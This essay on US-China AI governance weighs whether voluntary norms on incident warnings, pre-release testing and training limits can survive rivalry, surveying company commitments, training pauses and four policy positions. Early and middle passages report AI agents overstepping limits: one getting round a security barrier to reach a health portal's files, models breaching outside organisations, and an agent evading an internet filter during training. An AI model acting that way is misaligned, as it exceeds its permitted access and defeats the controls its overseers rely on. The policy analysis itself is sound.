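The break-in at Hugging Face and the breach of the Australian health portal showed that AI agents can do serious things their developers did not intend. In the Australian case, according to CCTV News, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data in June got round a security barrier, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. CCTV News also describes a case, reported by CNN, in which American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship that an earlier report had said was carrying nuclear material. An officer then discovered that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

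None of this shows that AI could overpower a state. In the ship case, people trusted a bad report, which can happen without any loss of control. But officials now have some evidence of the danger, which should raise their estimate of q.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet slowed AI development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes both parts of China's position in September. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival, but the article did not call for slower development. jacquesthibs reports that the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this warning the strongest of its kind in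 such an authoritative outlet.

### Breaches that stay hidden

The second premise is true of only some promises. A foreign agent in a government's own networks is fairly easy to notice, large training runs are harder, and automated AI research is very hard.

The Australian breach adds a difficulty, because the developer, OpenAI, did not know about it either until a review in August. It emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September, nearly three months after the breach. A government that promises to pass on warnings promptly depends on companies that may be slow to notice what their own systems have done.

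If the second premise were false and rivals could see every breach immediately, most of the argument would fail. The honest side could resume its own work before the cheat's lead became large, so even a race with a decisive prize would be hard to win by cheating. The remaining danger would be a sudden breakthrough that gave the honest side no time to respond. If breaches stay hidden but no lead is decisive, the cheat benefits for longer but still has something to lose when its rival finds out. The argument is therefore strongest where both premises hold, probably in automated AI research and perhaps in secret training runs.

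### Companies that make promises and change them

AI differs from most subjects of arms control because private companies develop much of it. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that several competing companies drive development in the United States. A government may sincerely promise restraint but find that its companies do not want it.

#### From Seoul to the training pauses

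At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk would be intolerable before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

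In March 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published policies, so several had missed the deadline. xAI had published only a draft, and then missed its own date for the final version. The companies chose their own thresholds, and no outside body decided whether they had crossed them. Critics could still cite the commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

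Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had contained one of the industry's firmest promises, to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is hard to reconcile with the promise it and other companies made in Seoul, which had no exception for close competition.

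Anthropic's reasoning follows the logic of the race models, and Gan's results partly support it. In a version with three competing companies, the most dangerous period of development takes 18 months if they race and 69 months if they all follow a common rule. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. (The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is a starting assumption, not an estimate.)

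Later in 2026 companies did stop some of their training. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks after its own models breached outside organisations. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models because an agent had got around an internet filter during training. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

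These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop expensive work at short notice without being forced to, but weaker evidence that it would stop to keep a promise. Each company was responding to a failure of its own systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic could decide for themselves when to resume. They also had a commercial reason to fix a model that might attack their customers.

#### The White House accord

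On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. The audits may help the companies find problems, but they don't change the incentive to race. In the model, even raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%.

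Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that American AI companies have felt the most pressure to race from one another, though they often say they must race because of China. If she is right, an American law that slowed all of them equally could relieve much of that pressure without any promise from China.

#### Chinese pledges and rules

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to test their models and maintain safety teams, but like the companies in Seoul, they accepted no penalty for breaking their promises.

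China relies more on the state. According to CNA, China's emerging system combines duties on developers with official standards, security assessments and outside testing. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required security assessments for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. But these rules exempt models that developers do not offer to the public, so they support a promise to test models before release much better than they support a limit on internal research.

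Beijing has many ways to make a Chinese company obey, but as with Russia and REvil, it is less clear that it would want to. Mint notes that China is trying to develop AI faster while tightening its control over the risks, and Chen's warnings gave priority to political stability. A Chinese inspector might therefore check more carefully whether a chatbot criticises the Party than whether an internal model could escape.

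#### Whether domestic law helps

Domestic law can make a voluntary promise more dependable, because a government that has to repeal a law before breaking its promise gives its rival some notice. Suppose Congress and the Chinese government each required companies to report any AI agent that entered a foreign network. Either could abandon the promise by changing its rules, but it would probably have to do so in public. Companies would also face penalties at home that a foreign rival could not impose.

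California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It shows that a government can make such reporting mandatory, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office, which has no direct channel to the Chinese government, and 15 days is too slow for a warning meant to prevent a war. Trump has also tried to stop US states from regulating AI.

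A law does not restrain a government that secretly exempts its own armed forces or tells its inspectors to ignore violations. China would worry about classified American projects, and the United States would doubt that Chinese courts could hold the Communist Party to a published rule. A legal limit on training would be harder to pass than a duty to report, because companies would fear having to obey it while foreign competitors cheated. Legislators could address that fear by having the limit lapse if the other country broke its promise, but they would still need a way to detect the breach.

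The third premise is therefore too broad. Competition weakens companies' own promises, but governments can choose to enforce reporting and testing. If they do, the argument is much weaker against those two norms. It remains fairly strong against limits on training and automated research, because the government itself might want its companies to cheat.

### Fixed limits and Liu Chong's alternative

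Any fixed limit on training computation becomes outdated as algorithms improve. A limit on what models can do also becomes outdated, because developers find new abilities that the negotiators did not think to list. Still, a fixed limit makes clear to both sides what they promised.

Liu Chong directs a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. In an article published on 28 September 2026, he argued that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a permanent line between safe and unsafe. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, he proposed that the two countries track how the risks change and agree on a matching level of response.

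They would first need common definitions. Liu wants them to agree on how much autonomy makes a model dangerous, when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. They could keep different policies and would not have to share model weights or core technology. He hopes this minimal cooperation would continue even if competition worsened. He also wants closer supervision of leading companies, and asks American ones to publish more, since most of their best models are closed.

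As an invented example, a version of his plan might have three levels. At the first, companies would only report test results. At the second, reached when a model could copy itself to other computers, governments would exchange warnings. At the third, reached when a model repeatedly escaped its developer's controls, training would stop until the developer had fixed the cause. New algorithms would not make such a scheme obsolete, because it depends on what a model does rather than how much computation went into it.

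But Liu's plan replaces a limit that goes out of date with a standard that either side can dispute. The two governments would have to agree on which level had been reached when one of them stood to lose from the answer. If an American model escaped during a test, Washington could call the test unrealistic while Beijing demanded a halt. A state can easily deny that a flexible rule applies, and each revision of the rule gives both sides another chance to bargain for an advantage.

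Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute of technology and cyber security, is more willing to set limits. In HK01's *習近平訪美*, she describes AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither side will pause alone, and calls for incident warnings and red lines around high-risk conduct. Some red lines of this kind, such as a promise that a human must decide to launch a nuclear weapon, mean the same whatever model is in use, but one against "dangerous autonomy" would need the definitions that Liu asks for.

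The best arrangement may combine the two, with a fixed procedure and terms that change. The governments could set a numerical limit for a year, name the technical staff who will review it, and agree that the old limit stands until they adopt a new one. The limit could still become outdated if they failed to agree, but neither side could escape it by refusing to negotiate.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because rivals can revise a norm's text. They could easily update a duty to warn. But even an up-to-date training limit would fail if a government expected cheating to give it a decisive lead and could cheat undetected.

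### What the main positions predict

People who accept parts of this argument draw very different conclusions from it. Four positions matter most for the norms on warning, testing, training limits and automated AI research.

#### A binding treaty or red lines

Supporters of a treaty think the stakes are too high for a promise that either side can drop. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international agreement on unacceptable AI risks by the end of 2026. An open letter the following month called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. The Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi argued for putting safety first in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview about that letter. He said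 one country could build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone would require international cooperation (China Daily).

The strongest argument for a treaty is that it could bring inspectors, common penalties and matching domestic laws, so no government or company would have to hold back alone. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collects statements by Chinese scholars and others as evidence that Beijing might be interested in one. But MIRI, an American research institute that wants to halt the AI race, chose these statements because they were encouraging, and many of the speakers are academics who do not decide policy.

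On this view, a duty to warn may last without a treaty but does little about the main danger. Competitive pressure will turn testing into a formality, and voluntary limits on training or automated research will fail. The weakness in this argument is that a treaty does not by itself provide inspectors. A government that refuses inspectors under a voluntary norm will probably refuse them under a treaty too.

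#### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. A state that saw a rival making such a bid could disrupt the rival's AI training with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction.

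Threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance is the most direct answer to the first premise, because the punishment would come before the rival had won. If the threat held, states would avoid huge, conspicuous training runs without having to trust each other or promise anything. However, a state would have to recognise the bid in time and be able to stop it through sabotage. Work on algorithms or automated research spread across ordinary data centres would offer no obvious target. A state that mistook a commercial project for a bid for dominance might also start the war it was trying to prevent.

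Deterrence could make governments less likely to warn each other, because a government that reported an unusually capable model escaping its controls would also be telling its rival which laboratory to attack.

#### A few norms meant to outlive rivalry

Liu's minimum framework belongs here, and so does the approach of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. An article on its site (CISS) says the two powers should look for areas where cooperation is practical and benefits both. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants that conversation to cover what both governments should do about losing control of frontier models.

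These promises are attractive because they require little of either side, so quarrels over chips or Taiwan need not end them. Supporters would expect warnings to last and testing to survive as an exchange of methods. They would leave training limits until the two governments had some experience working together. On automated research, the governments could start by agreeing on definitions.

Modest cooperation has broken down before. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and a two-year freeze followed, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Accounts differ on whether the new channel has started. Kevin Rudd, president of the Asia Society, told CCTV News around the beginning of October that he understood it was already running, but in November Scott Bessent still spoke of it as something to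 be established.

#### The White House's refusal of international control

Trump promised in Shenzhen to oppose global regulation of AI. He also does not want to "integrate" American AI development with China's and would rather keep the American lead, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*. Bessent says, more mildly, that cooperation on risks has to coexist with strategic competition (Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*).

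The strongest argument for this policy starts from the same premises as the argument against voluntary norms. If China could break a training limit in secret, an American government that kept its promise might give up a decisive lead for nothing. National rules and voluntary audits can change quickly, and warnings help both sides without slowing either. The policy depends on the United States staying ahead and keeping control of what its companies build. It offers no good protection if the race itself makes losing control likely, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened inside the leading companies.

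The table compares the four positions. Few of their supporters address all four norms, so some of the entries are inferences from their reasoning.

| Position | Warning | Testing before release | Training limits | Limits on automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty or red lines | May last, but too modest | Becomes a formality unless the law requires it | Fail without inspectors | Fail without very intrusive inspection |
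| Threat of sabotage | Rarer, because a warning may reveal a target | Little affected | Fear may hold back the largest visible runs | Fail, because rivals cannot see a breach |
| A few lasting norms | Lasts through disputes | Lasts as an exchange of methods | Premature for now | Begin with shared definitions |
| White House | Worth having | Useful if it stays under national control | Would help China catch up | Would help China catch up |

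Evidence could settle part of the disagreement over training limits. If sealed computers let inspectors check a run without exposing a company's secrets, the treaty's supporters would have a way to detect hidden breaches, and the White House would lose one of its better reasons for refusing. Automated AI research is a harder problem for all of them, because a breach would leave few traces.
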